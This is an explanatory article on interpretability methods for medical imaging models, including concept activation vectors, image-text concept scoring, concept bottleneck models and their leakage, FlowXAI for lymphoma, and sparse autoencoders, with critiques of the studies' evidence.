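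Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could establish in another way. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions written across them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions, so a network that still recognised cabs must have been using the picture. TCAV scores closely followed the results of this test. When 50 people tried to judge from heat maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

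### The diabetic retinopathy test

The medical test in the same paper used a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that threatens the sight of people with diabetes. The grades run from 0, no disease, to 4, the most advanced stage. Doctors grade the disease by looking for findings such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. At grade 4, findings that doctors associate with that grade had high TCAV scores, and a finding irrelevant to it had a low score.

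The model and the doctors differed on grade 1, which is mild disease. Microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did a category of aneurysms labelled HMA, which is more common at grade 2. The model also often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at grade 1.

The high score for HMA explains the grading errors less well than Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues suggest. A high score at grade 1 means, by the test's definition, that moving towards HMA raises the model's score for grade 1. That alone would make the model grade moderate cases as mild, which is the opposite of the error they describe. The result does suggest that the model separates the two grades differently from doctors. Showing that HMA caused the errors would require reducing its influence and counting the errors again, and they report no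 such experiment.

Agreement with doctors also needs checking. Laser scars are on the doctors' list, but they show that somebody has already diagnosed and treated the disease. A model that relied on them would resemble the pneumothorax models that relied on chest drains, even though a clinician would recognise the finding.

### Signs that clinicians measure

Many signs are matters of degree. Pathologists who grade breast cancer judge how far the cell nuclei depart from normal in size and appearance, and a yes-or-no label for "large nuclei" would discard most of that information. Graziani and colleagues use regression concept vectors, which replace the two sets of images with a measurement:

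c(x) = v · z(x) + error

Here c(x) is the measurement for image x, such as the area of its nuclei, and z(x) is the model's list of internal numbers for that image. The computer finds the *v* that makes the errors as small as possible. R² is the share of variation in the measurement that the fit explains, and it shows how well the model encodes that measurement. A value of 1 means the fit is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

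To test use, they calculate *g·v* for each image, as before, and combine the results into a relevance score:

relevance = R² × (mean of *g·v*) / (standard deviation of *g·v*)

They then divide every measurement's score by the largest absolute score, so the results lie between −1 and 1. A negative score means a larger measurement makes the class less likely. The ratio stays the same if every *g·v* is ten times as large, so it measures how consistent an effect is, not how large.

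Their main example is a network that classifies small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients as tumour or not, with 92% accuracy. They took the measurements from 300 other patches of breast tissue, in which annotators had outlined the nuclei by hand. The team dropped two measures of shape that fitted poorly. The table gives the results for the other four measures, with R² from the deepest layer they tested.

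| Property of the nuclei | R² | TCAV score | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast of the texture | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity of the texture | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.64 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

Nuclei with high contrast raised the tumour score, while uniform nuclei lowered it. This agrees with pathologists, who treat irregular nuclei as a warning sign. The network encoded the area of nuclei nearly as well as the texture measures, but area had little consistent effect on the tumour score. A larger area raised the score in only 34% of cases, although its average effect was slightly positive. Graziani and colleagues conclude that their explanations are in line with clinical guidelines, which holds better for texture than for size. The −1.00 for correlation means only that it had the strongest relevance of the four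 measurements, and a fifth with a stronger score would have shrunk all the others.

The same group studied retinopathy of prematurity, a retinal disease in premature babies that can cause blindness. In its severe form, called plus disease, the blood vessels are abnormally wide and twisted. A network sorted images into normal, pre-plus and plus, and the researchers compared its internal numbers with six measurements of the vessels. When they averaged each layer's numbers over the image, R² ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across the layers and was highest for mean vessel diameter. In an earlier study of the same task, *Improved interpretability for computer-aided severity assessment of retinopathy of prematurity*, Graziani, Brown and colleagues (2019) found that the vessels' curvature, diameter and tortuosity (how much they twist) were relevant to the classification.

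These results are less surprising than they seem, because the classifier received only a black-and-white map of the vessels, which another network had made from each photograph. The 2020 fits also have a problem, because they pooled normal and plus images. If the difference between those two groups accounted for half of the variation in curvature, a network that encoded only the diagnosis would reach an R² of 0.5 for curvature. The 2019 study avoided this by fitting each group separately.

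### Signs described in words

Someone has to label or measure all these images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, describes curating labels as the work required to get explanations that clinicians can check directly. An image-text model greatly reduces this work. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. Afterwards, a user can type a phrase such as "ulcer", and the distance between its embedding and a photograph's embedding serves as a score for how strongly the photograph shows an ulcer.

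MONET is an image-text model for dermatology. Its developers trained it on 105,550 skin images with descriptions from medical articles and textbooks, and tested it on 1,645 photographs that experts had labelled for skin findings. Across the 21 findings with at least 30 examples each, MONET's mean AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for both CLIP, a general image-text model, and a network trained on the experts' labels. MONET's AUROC exceeded 0.7 for 19 of the 21 findings, compared with 9 for CLIP and 11 for the network trained on the labels.

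MONET's scores describe photographs, not the inside of a diagnostic model, but they can be used to look for causes of the model's errors. The method sorts test images into groups that look alike, finds the groups in which the model does badly, and compares each with a similar group in which it does well. The findings whose scores differ most between the two groups are candidates for the cause of the errors.

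They tested this by planting shortcuts. In each trial, they trained a model on 500 malignant images that all showed a certain finding, such as a crust, and 500 benign images that did not. They then tested it on images with the association reversed. Over 100 trials, the mean AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.458. The planted finding ranked first on the list of candidates in 59% of trials and in the top three in 89%. With CLIP, the figures were 27% and 66%. These success rates overstate how reliably the planted finding was identified, because about 20 groups per trial had below-average accuracy and a correct answer for any one of them counted as a success.

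The method also suggested why a real model failed to transfer between hospitals. Redness was more common in benign lesions in the images from Vienna, but more common in malignant lesions, which included cancers other than melanoma, in those from Barcelona. A model trained on the Vienna images had an AUROC of 0.885 on those images and 0.707 on the Barcelona images. In one group that MONET described with terms such as "erythema" (redness) and "salmon", the model classified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign. A model trained in Barcelona made the opposite error in Vienna, classifying 103 of 197 benign lesions in a pinkish group as malignant. These opposite errors make it plausible that the models used redness, but the evidence is indirect because the developers did not change the colour of the images and measure the effect on the score, as DeGrave and colleagues did for colour balance.

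Newer image-text models have clinical terms built into their training. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026) introduces ConceptCLIP, a model trained on 23 million combinations of an image, a text and concepts from a standard medical vocabulary.

### Naming the units of a mammography network

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses an image-text model to label the units of a network with phrases. Of the 763 candidate phrases, 369 concern mammography and 394 are everyday words for things such as materials and colours. Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and reports, scores how well each phrase matches each image in a test collection. For each unit in the network under study, the researchers find the 100 mammograms to which it responds most strongly. They label the unit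 with the phrase that best matches those mammograms, after adjusting for phrases that match almost everything. They count a phrase as learned if its similarity to a unit reaches the average for that layer.

By this standard, a network trained on mammograms had learned 298 phrases and missed 465. It had learned 240 of the 369 mammography phrases, or 65%, and missed the other 129. Salahuddin and colleagues then removed the missed phrases that the network had learned in slightly different words, which left 54 missed mammography concepts. Of these, 24 were ultrasound or MRI concepts that would not appear on a mammogram. Six concerned architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern. Radiologists care about that sign, but it is often subtle, and the researchers suspect that the training images contained few examples.

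They also trained the network further to detect suspicious calcifications (small deposits of calcium). After this training, it matched more phrases for the shape of calcifications, mostly benign types such as "eggshell" and "rim-like". It no longer matched "amorphous calcification", a type associated with cancer, although it reached an AUROC of 0.975 at detecting suspicious calcifications.

The names are probably less precise than they look. For one unit, the five best-matching phrases all contained the word "calcification", and the top five images all showed calcifications, but a radiologist could confirm only three of the phrases. One of the other two was "stable calcification", which nobody can judge from a single image, because "stable" means unchanged since an earlier one. Another unit responded to breast implants and matched "peri-implant fluid", which a mammogram does not show. Salahuddin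 and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be matching keywords. This may be because part of Mammo-CLIP's training text came from templates, as one of its two mammogram collections had no written reports.

The count of learned phrases is even less certain. Because the threshold is an average, some phrases will pass it in any network, however little the network has learned. The mammography network also "learned" 58 of the 394 everyday words, which suggests that many matches are accidental. The network under study was Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder, so the same error could affect both a unit and its name. The method would also list a sign as missed if the network encoded it only across many units. Even a correctly named unit may have no influence on the diagnosis.

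TextCAVs, a method from Nicolson's doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), can test for that influence without example images. It fits a linear conversion from the embeddings of an image-text model to the internal numbers of the diagnostic model. Applying this conversion to the embedding of a phrase gives a direction *v*, which is used to calculate *g·v* as usual. Nicolson shows how engineers can use this to debug a chest X-ray classifier, for instance one whose training images for some diseases often contain tubes and other devices. The result depends on how accurate the conversion is and how well the image-text model represents the phrase.

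### Directions that change between layers

A concept activation vector belongs to one layer, and a vector from the next layer may give a different result. Nicolson and colleagues proved that vectors from two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the calculation between the layers takes a special form, which a trained network is unlikely to have. They then measured the disagreement between layers on artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes, for which they knew which features determined the correct label. In one case, a cross appeared to raise the score at one layer and lower it at another, although classifiers could identify shapes from every layer with over 93% accuracy. For 23% of the combinations of concept and class tested, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. The figure was 14% in a network for everyday photographs.

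Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which reveals any disagreement between layers but does not resolve it. In a melanoma classifier, a ruler in the photograph seemed to raise the cancer score at one layer and lower it at a later one. The vectors for the ruler at the two layers were almost equally accurate, so the researchers drew no conclusion about rulers.

### Concepts that occur together

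Signs that often occur together are a harder problem. Suppose a model has one internal number for the blue-whitish veil and another for regression, and its cancer score depends only on regression. Many of the example photographs of veils also show regression, so the vector for "veil" comes out as (0.8, 0.6). The gradient is (0, 1), so *g·v* is 0.6 for every patient. The veil gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.0, although the model doesn't use it. Comparing the examples with random images doesn't help, because many of the veil photographs still show regression each time the researcher trains the vector.

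Nicolson and colleagues produced this error in their artificial pictures. They trained a network to find striped triangles in a collection where only triangles were red. "Red" scored highly, as did "striped" and "triangle". Yet the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it was probably not using red.

One remedy is to compare the vectors with each other. If the vectors for veil and regression point in similar directions, a researcher cannot attribute an effect to one sign alone. Another is to use the relative vector of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, which separates two named concepts from each other instead of one concept from random images. In the example above, photographs of veils without regression and of regression without veils would give a vector of about (0.7, −0.7). Its product with the gradient is −0.7, which correctly shows that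 regression matters more. The relative vector requires enough photographs of each sign without the other, and it helps only if the researcher already suspects the second sign.

### Dependence on the chosen examples

A concept vector depends as much on the images without the sign as on the images with it. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a melanoma classifier that had an AUROC of 0.91. They took 70 images per concept from a public collection that experts had labelled using the 7-point checklist. Linear classifiers separating these images from random ones were only 50 to 65% accurate, so the resulting vectors hardly represented the signs. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the random images were replaced with images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. For rulers and for dark corners or borders, which have nothing to do with the disease, accuracy was 80 to 90%.

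The better vectors had the wrong meaning. The vector for regular blood vessels resembled the one for irregular vessels more than it resembled any other vector, although the two signs are opposites and their vectors should have pointed in different directions. Both sets of examples had been compared with the same images of moles without visible vessels, so the vectors probably represented little more than the presence of vessels.

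Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked plausible. Atypical and irregular signs scored high for melanoma, many of the scores agreed across layers, and the scores for rulers and dark edges were often not significant. A dermatologist could easily have concluded from these results that the model reasoned like an expert. This is a good reason to check what a vector represents before looking at its score, since people are less likely to check once they have seen a score that matches clinical expectations.

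Even the position of a sign in the example images can affect its vector. The vector for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifiers more accurate, but the vector still depended more on some edges than on others.

### Signs that nobody tested

All these methods can test only the concepts on the researcher's list. In the toy model from the first section, the veil would have a TCAV score of 1.0, but the more influential pink tint would not appear in the results unless someone tested it. A TCAV score does not measure how much of the model's behaviour a concept explains, so a list of high scores does not show how much the listed concepts explain together.

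Graziani and colleagues accept that nobody can test every possible concept, so they suggest starting with general properties such as texture, then adding others in discussion with clinicians, including things that should not matter, such as watermarks and written annotations. Some methods extract a model's own features without any list. Image-text models allow much longer lists, but these still contain only the concepts that someone thought to include. When MONET's developers compared malignant and benign images in a collection of more than 70,000, one of the strongest associations with benign lesions was an orange sticker, which dermatologists had used mainly to mark lesions in children. The developers found this association because "orange sticker" was one of the phrases they had chosen to test.

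## Can a model be built to decide in clinical terms?

Even after a finished model has been searched for signs, it may still rely on something nobody thought to test. A developer can avoid part of this problem by building the model so that it first identifies named signs and then bases its diagnosis only on them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks and gave it its current name.

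A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns the image x into a short list of scores, c = g(x), with one score for each named concept. The second, f, calculates the diagnosis from that list, y = f(c), and never receives the image. For moles, the list could contain the seven signs of the 7-point checklist. If f gave each sign the one or two points the checklist assigns it and added them up, it would be the checklist, but normally f learns its own weights.

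The developer needs training images that carry both concept labels and a diagnosis. Once the model is in use, it needs only the image.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels while g learns separately to predict those labels from images. f receives g's predictions only when the model is in use, and these contain errors that were not in f's training data.

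In sequential training, g is trained first, and the second part is then trained on g's predictions. The second part can therefore give less weight to a concept that g predicts badly.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a single total:

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the concepts

The developer chooses λ. When λ is small, the concept scores can stop matching the concepts they are named after wherever that improves the diagnosis, and when λ is zero the model is an ordinary network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

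### The knee X-ray experiment

Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 people who had, or were at high risk of, osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease. The task was to predict the severity grade that radiologists had assigned, on a scale the team reduced to four levels, 0 to 3. The bottleneck's ten concepts described narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and hardened bone in different parts of the knee. The team dropped eight other concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images, too rare for the model to learn well, and including them made its grades less accurate.

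They also tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The error for knees is the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical difference between the predicted and true grades.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
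| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. But this test favoured the bottleneck, because radiologists use those same signs to assign the grade. The bottleneck was therefore trained on the intermediate steps of the judgement it had to imitate, while the ordinary network was trained only on the result. On birds, even the best bottleneck made more mistakes than the ordinary network.

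The bottleneck also predicted the signs more accurately than linear probes fitted to the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues reported an average error in the knee concepts of 0.53 for the bottleneck and 0.68 for the probes.

### Correcting a concept

Because f uses only the list, a clinician who disagrees with a score can overwrite it and see the diagnosis change. For example, a radiologist who recognises a supposed bone spur as an artefact can set that score to zero. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with those recorded in the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

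No radiologist used the model in this experiment, although most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist's reading, as they would in practice. The recorded values may also make the result look better than it should. Except for joint space narrowing, radiologists had assessed the signs only in people who had definite osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in entering zero for everyone else. A "corrected" zero can therefore give the model information that no radiologist could see in one X-ray, namely that the person never had definite osteoarthritis in either knee at any visit.

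How much a correction helps depends on how the model was trained. The independent bottleneck had the lowest error once all ten concepts were replaced, because its second part, f, had learned from true values. A joint bottleneck with λ at 0.01 became slightly worse when it received the true values, because its f had learned from scores that were poorly aligned with the concepts they were named after.

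### How a score can carry a hidden message

A concept score has decimals, and the decimals can contain information that the concept's name does not mention. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a bottleneck for moles has one concept, the blue-whitish veil, and doctors had drawn in ink around many of the melanomas in the training photographs. The model gives a mole with a veil 0.55 if there is ink on the skin and 0.51 if there is none. A dermatologist would read both scores as a faint veil. A check of concept accuracy that counts anything above 0.5 as "present" would mark both as correct. The second part then calculates:

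melanoma score = σ(100 × (c − 0.53))

This gives a melanoma score of 0.88 for the mole with ink and 0.12 for the mole without. The screen shows "veil" as the explanation in both cases, although the ink caused the difference in scores. If the dermatologist confirms the veil by setting c to 1, the score rises to almost 1 for both moles, including the one the model had just classified as harmless.

Joint training with a small λ rewards such a code, but leakage can occur without that incentive. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that a concept score is calculated from the image and so preserves some of the image's structure. The paper uses a toy dataset to show that concept scores can help predict the target even when the true concept label does not.

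Long concept lists make leakage easier. If an embedding has 768 numbers and the bottleneck computes 768 different weighted sums of them, f can recover the entire embedding from those sums, whatever they are called. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite studies in which random words worked as well as sensible concepts once the list was about half as long as the embedding.

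### Tests and remedies for leakage

One test compares the scores with yes-or-no values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the diagnosis that the scores add to the yes-or-no concepts. In the ink example, suppose half the moles with a veil are melanomas and the ink marks exactly those. A mole with a veil then has a 50% chance of being a melanoma, but its score shows whether it is one. The leakage is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

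Information can also leak from one concept to another, as when the score for a veil reveals whether the mole shows regression. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures this separately from leakage about the diagnosis. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage by taking the concepts least related to the diagnosis and predicting the diagnosis first from their true labels, then from the model's scores for them. If the scores predict it better, they contain information about the diagnosis that the labels don't.

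*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a blunter method: it shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that "veil" applies to a random set of moles, and retrains the model. If the model still diagnoses accurately, its accuracy cannot come from the meaning of the concepts. LF-CBM, an existing design that needs no hand-labelled concepts, leaked strongly in these tests.

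The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. Both moles in the example would then get a 1, and the hidden message would disappear. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, because a doubtful veil at 0.51 and an obvious one at 0.99 both become 1. Independent training is another remedy, since f is trained without the model's scores and so cannot learn a code from them.

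De Santis and colleagues instead limit how many concepts can influence a decision. They multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many concepts it takes to reach 95% of the total. They then train f so that this count averages five. This reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, as bottlenecks built on random words still identified birds far more accurately than chance.

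Their experiments also exposed a fault in how one earlier method labelled its images. That method matched the ordinary network's accuracy with only one or two random words per decision, because its labelling program had looked for each word only in pictures of the species assigned to that word. The word became another name for the species. A dermatologist who labels veils after reading the pathology report could introduce the same fault into a medical dataset.

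### Taking concepts from radiology reports

Radiologists' reports on X-rays already contain much of the labelling that a bottleneck needs. In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024), a consultant radiologist highlighted informative phrases in 100 reports, which yielded 28 concepts. A program then searched every report for these concepts, ignoring negated mentions such as "no nodule".

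The first part of the model learned these phrases badly, and its top guess captured only 27.3% of those in the reports. The radiologist then merged the 28 phrases into six broader signs of the kind taught to medical students, such as "mass" and "nodule", and the figure rose to 97.1%. The model's F1 score for lung cancer rose from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary network. F1 combines precision, the share of positive results that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found. The test set had only 238 X-rays, but the improvement is large. The broader signs worked better here because many of the original phrases were rare or nearly synonymous.

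The same team extended the method to five diseases in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025). A radiologist listed the 17 signs in about 20 minutes. On 3,590 test X-rays, the resulting model, XpertXAI, had an F1 of 0.866, compared with 0.740 for an ordinary network. XpertXAI used a decision tree for f, and replacing it with a small neural network lowered the F1 to 0.688.

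The bottleneck may not have improved diagnosis this much. The team reports an F1 score for the ordinary network that is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731). This is impossible when all three are averaged in the same way, so the team must have used different averages. The disease labels also came from a program that read the same reports as the program that found the signs, so the model may partly have learned how radiologists' wording maps onto the first program's labels.

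Some of the 17 signs explain very little. The only sign for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what cardiomegaly means, so when a bottleneck bases the diagnosis on that sign, its explanation only restates the diagnosis.

### Scoring concepts with an image-text model

An image-text model can also serve as the first part, g. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) use one to compare a photograph of a mole with a list of phrases. They put the phrases that score above a threshold into a prompt and ask a language model whether the mole is a melanoma. Neither model needs further training, and a clinician can correct the result by editing the phrases.

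This approach outperformed a standard concept bottleneck on three public collections when it used the best image-text model, which its developers had already adapted to dermoscopic images. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 8, 1.5 and 5 percentage points higher, with the smallest gain on the collection labelled with the 7-point checklist.

The language model receives words and no decimals, so it cannot distinguish 0.51 from 0.55. Patrício and colleagues also tried adding a few diagnosed cases to the prompt, chosen because their photographs resembled the new one. On one collection, adding a single case raised balanced accuracy to as much as 85%. Part of that gain probably does not come from the concepts, since the diagnosis of a similar-looking mole is evidence about the new mole whatever signs are listed. The language model is also harder to inspect than the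 weighted sum it replaces.

### Building the bottleneck from a trained model

De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan take the concepts from an ordinary network that has already learned the task. They reason that a list of concepts written in advance may omit what the network needs or include what no image can show. Lists that language models wrote for skin lesions, for example, contained "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

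Their method has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding as a few active features from a large dictionary, separates the trained network's features.
2. GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images and text, receives ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, and proposes a name.
3. The same model marks each named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
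4. The researchers train a new layer to predict these labels, and a weighted sum turns its predictions into a diagnosis.

De Santis and colleagues include the third step, even though the features already exist, because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature responds to. They train new concept scores on labels for the name, so the scores follow the name instead of the original feature.

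The method produced 73 concepts for a collection of skin lesions in seven categories. Naming and labelling them cost about $12, or 16 cents each. The original network classified 79.4% of the test images correctly. The bottleneck reached 72.8% with about five concepts per decision, and averaged 75.5% across limits of five to 30 concepts. The best competing bottleneck reached 64.6% with five. De Santis acknowledges in an Engineers Ireland article that uninterpretable models still outperform theirs.

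One of the errors shows how such a model can help a clinician. The model misclassified a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, mainly because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the classification.

The concept names are less reliable than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 supplied both the names and the labels, and no dermatologist's labels were available to check them. Several concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, perhaps because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting that marked the relevant region. The worst tenth of the skin concepts had an average AUROC of only 0.67, even when measured against GPT-4.1's own labels.

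Naming the concepts before training lets developers remove the bad ones. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which extracts concepts from a general image-text model, uses language models to reject any that describe the background or another shortcut. This would probably catch an orange sticker, but it would not catch a shortcut mislabelled as a clinical sign, such as a camera's warm colour balance labelled "pink skin".

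### FlowXAI and the order of a diagnosis

A model can also follow the order of clinical reasoning. Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) present FlowXAI, a model that classifies a group of cancers of the white blood cells, in *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma*. Its input comes from flow cytometry, in which laboratory staff add antibodies with fluorescent dyes to a blood sample. Each antibody attaches to a particular protein on the cells' surface, and an instrument measures how brightly each cell glows. Haematologists infer the type of lymphoma from the combination of proteins.

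FlowXAI works through a series of questions:

1. Is the sample typical enough to interpret, or should a person check it first?
2. Does the patient have a lymphoma?
3. If so, is it chronic lymphocytic leukaemia or a close relative, hairy cell leukaemia, or something else?
4. If it is something else, which of four common lymphomas is it?

The third question comes before the fourth because flow cytometry is often enough to diagnose those two leukaemias, while most other lymphomas require a tissue sample. Rare types are left to experts.

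FlowXAI uses small sets of rules to answer the diagnostic questions. The rules sort cells at thresholds, for example by selecting those with more than a certain amount of one protein and less than a certain amount of another. A haematologist can read every rule and look at the cells it selects. But the computer sets the thresholds, so haematologists may not have a name for the group of cells a rule selects. This makes FlowXAI less strict than a concept bottleneck, in which people fix the vocabulary beforehand.

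FlowXAI also labels each diagnosis "confident" if its sets of rules agree completely, "probable" if they nearly agree and "challenging" otherwise.

Thrun and colleagues evaluated FlowXAI on 19,493 blood samples from a laboratory in Munich, repeatedly training it on 80% and testing it on the rest. It distinguished lymphoma from healthy blood with 94.2% accuracy. For the finer distinctions, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement and isn't inflated when some diseases are much more common than others. The table gives this coefficient for the most detailed level of diagnosis and also covers a second experiment, in which FlowXAI was trained on only 512 samples.

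| FlowXAI's grade | Share of samples, full training | Coefficient | Share of samples, 512 for training | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 52–73% | 0.90 | 49% | 0.87 |
| Probable | 20–35% | 0.77 | 30% | 0.62 |
| Challenging | 7–12% | 0.60 | 21% | 0.23 |

An earlier neural network, trained on 18,274 samples, scored 0.83. Thrun and colleagues compare this with 0.85 for FlowXAI, but that figure leaves out the "challenging" samples, about 11% of the total. On all samples, FlowXAI scored 0.82. Using readable rules therefore loses little or no accuracy on this task, and a haematologist can use the grades to see which results to recheck. The result with 512 samples is impressive for rare diseases, but it applies only to the half of the samples that FlowXAI graded "confident".

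The evidence is also limited because the study used stored data, and nobody has yet tested FlowXAI in a working clinic. The researchers trained a new version on 200 samples from a second laboratory, in Marburg, which used different antibodies. That version separated lymphoma from healthy blood with 99% accuracy in "confident" cases and 69% in "challenging" ones. This shows that the method can be repeated elsewhere, but not that a finished model would work at another hospital.

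FlowXAI's grades were also of little use for three of the four common lymphomas, and Thrun and colleagues still leave those three to experts. The measurements seem to be the cause. When a program grouped the Munich samples by similarity, without knowing the diagnoses, two of the four types did not separate clearly. Doctors distinguish such lymphomas partly by tissue and genetic tests, so a model could not tell them apart from these antibodies alone, whatever vocabulary it used.

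Developers also have to revise a model built around clinical terms whenever specialists revise those terms. For example, FlowXAI's dataset includes B-cell prolymphocytic leukaemia, a term that the World Health Organization dropped from its classification in 2022.

### What a fixed vocabulary costs

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that strict bottlenecks are impractical because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With the bird task reduced to 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck whose two parts were trained independently identified 47.6% of the birds. Adding 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concepts raised accuracy to 73.3%.

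Unnamed numbers can make a model ignore corrections, since f can get the same information from them. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this by also training the model to answer correctly when given the true value of every concept. Corrections then improved its answers, and it predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model did. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in this model and the strict one. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two strict models with different random starting points. He calls this kind of leakage benign.

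The five largest weights are a poor guide to what decides the answer, because hundreds of small ones can together outweigh them. In at least 25% of photographs, the model with 500 unnamed numbers was right where the strict model was wrong, and the concepts alone cannot explain those correct answers. In a hospital, the unnamed numbers could just as easily record a chest drain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem of neural networks in general.

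Bottleneck models can also learn shortcuts, but a fixed vocabulary offers some protection. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so a background predicted a concept less reliably than it predicted a species. The bottleneck's error rate was still far above the 19.9% it had on normal photographs. The first part of a bottleneck is an ordinary network, so it can learn to recognise a sign by a shortcut. De Santis and colleagues say that nobody has a systematic way to rule this out.

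Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems mistaken if the bottleneck is strict, because anyone can recalculate its answer from the concept scores. An explanation based on those scores leaves out part of the disease but covers everything f used, which is no longer true when the bottleneck also contains 500 unnamed numbers.

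Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends largely on how doctors define the thing the model predicts. The grade of a knee X-ray is a summary of named signs, so a model limited to those signs loses almost no accuracy. A model that predicts the patient's pain from the same X-ray may need other properties, which the ten knee concepts would exclude. Skin cancer falls in between, because the signs help to predict the diagnosis without defining it. At De Santis and colleagues' strictest setting, the bottleneck would misclassify about 66 more lesions in every 1,000 than the original network.

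Corrections by dermatologists might recover some of those 66. Patrício and colleagues found that replacing wrongly predicted signs with the recorded ones improved diagnosis on all three of their collections, but their test assumes that the clinician always agrees with the record. Trained readers disagree about signs, so in practice some corrections would replace a right score with a wrong one.

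## How are a model's own features found and named?

De Santis and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts for a new bottleneck model. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to study a trained model as it is. They first separate the model's features, then look for words to describe them.

Researchers need the autoencoder because the individual numbers in an embedding are often polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated properties. The autoencoder is meant to recover a separate direction for each property, without anyone having to specify the properties beforehand.

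### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on embeddings saved from the model they are studying. It contains a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as there are numbers in the embedding. Each embedding goes through three steps:

1. The encoder gives every direction a score for how strongly it is present.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero.
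3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its direction and adds the results, which should give back the original embedding.

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this error small across the whole collection. Each direction then counts as one feature, which is active in an image if its score is above zero.

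Suppose the embedding is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each direction by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the embedding and adding the products, so A scores 3, B scores 4 and C scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the rule keeps only the largest score, the decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the error is zero. Keeping only B would give (0, 4) and a squared error of 9. Keeping both A and B would also rebuild the embedding exactly, but with two active features instead of one. If C is the direction for a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the sparse version replaces the embedding's two unexplained numbers with one finding.

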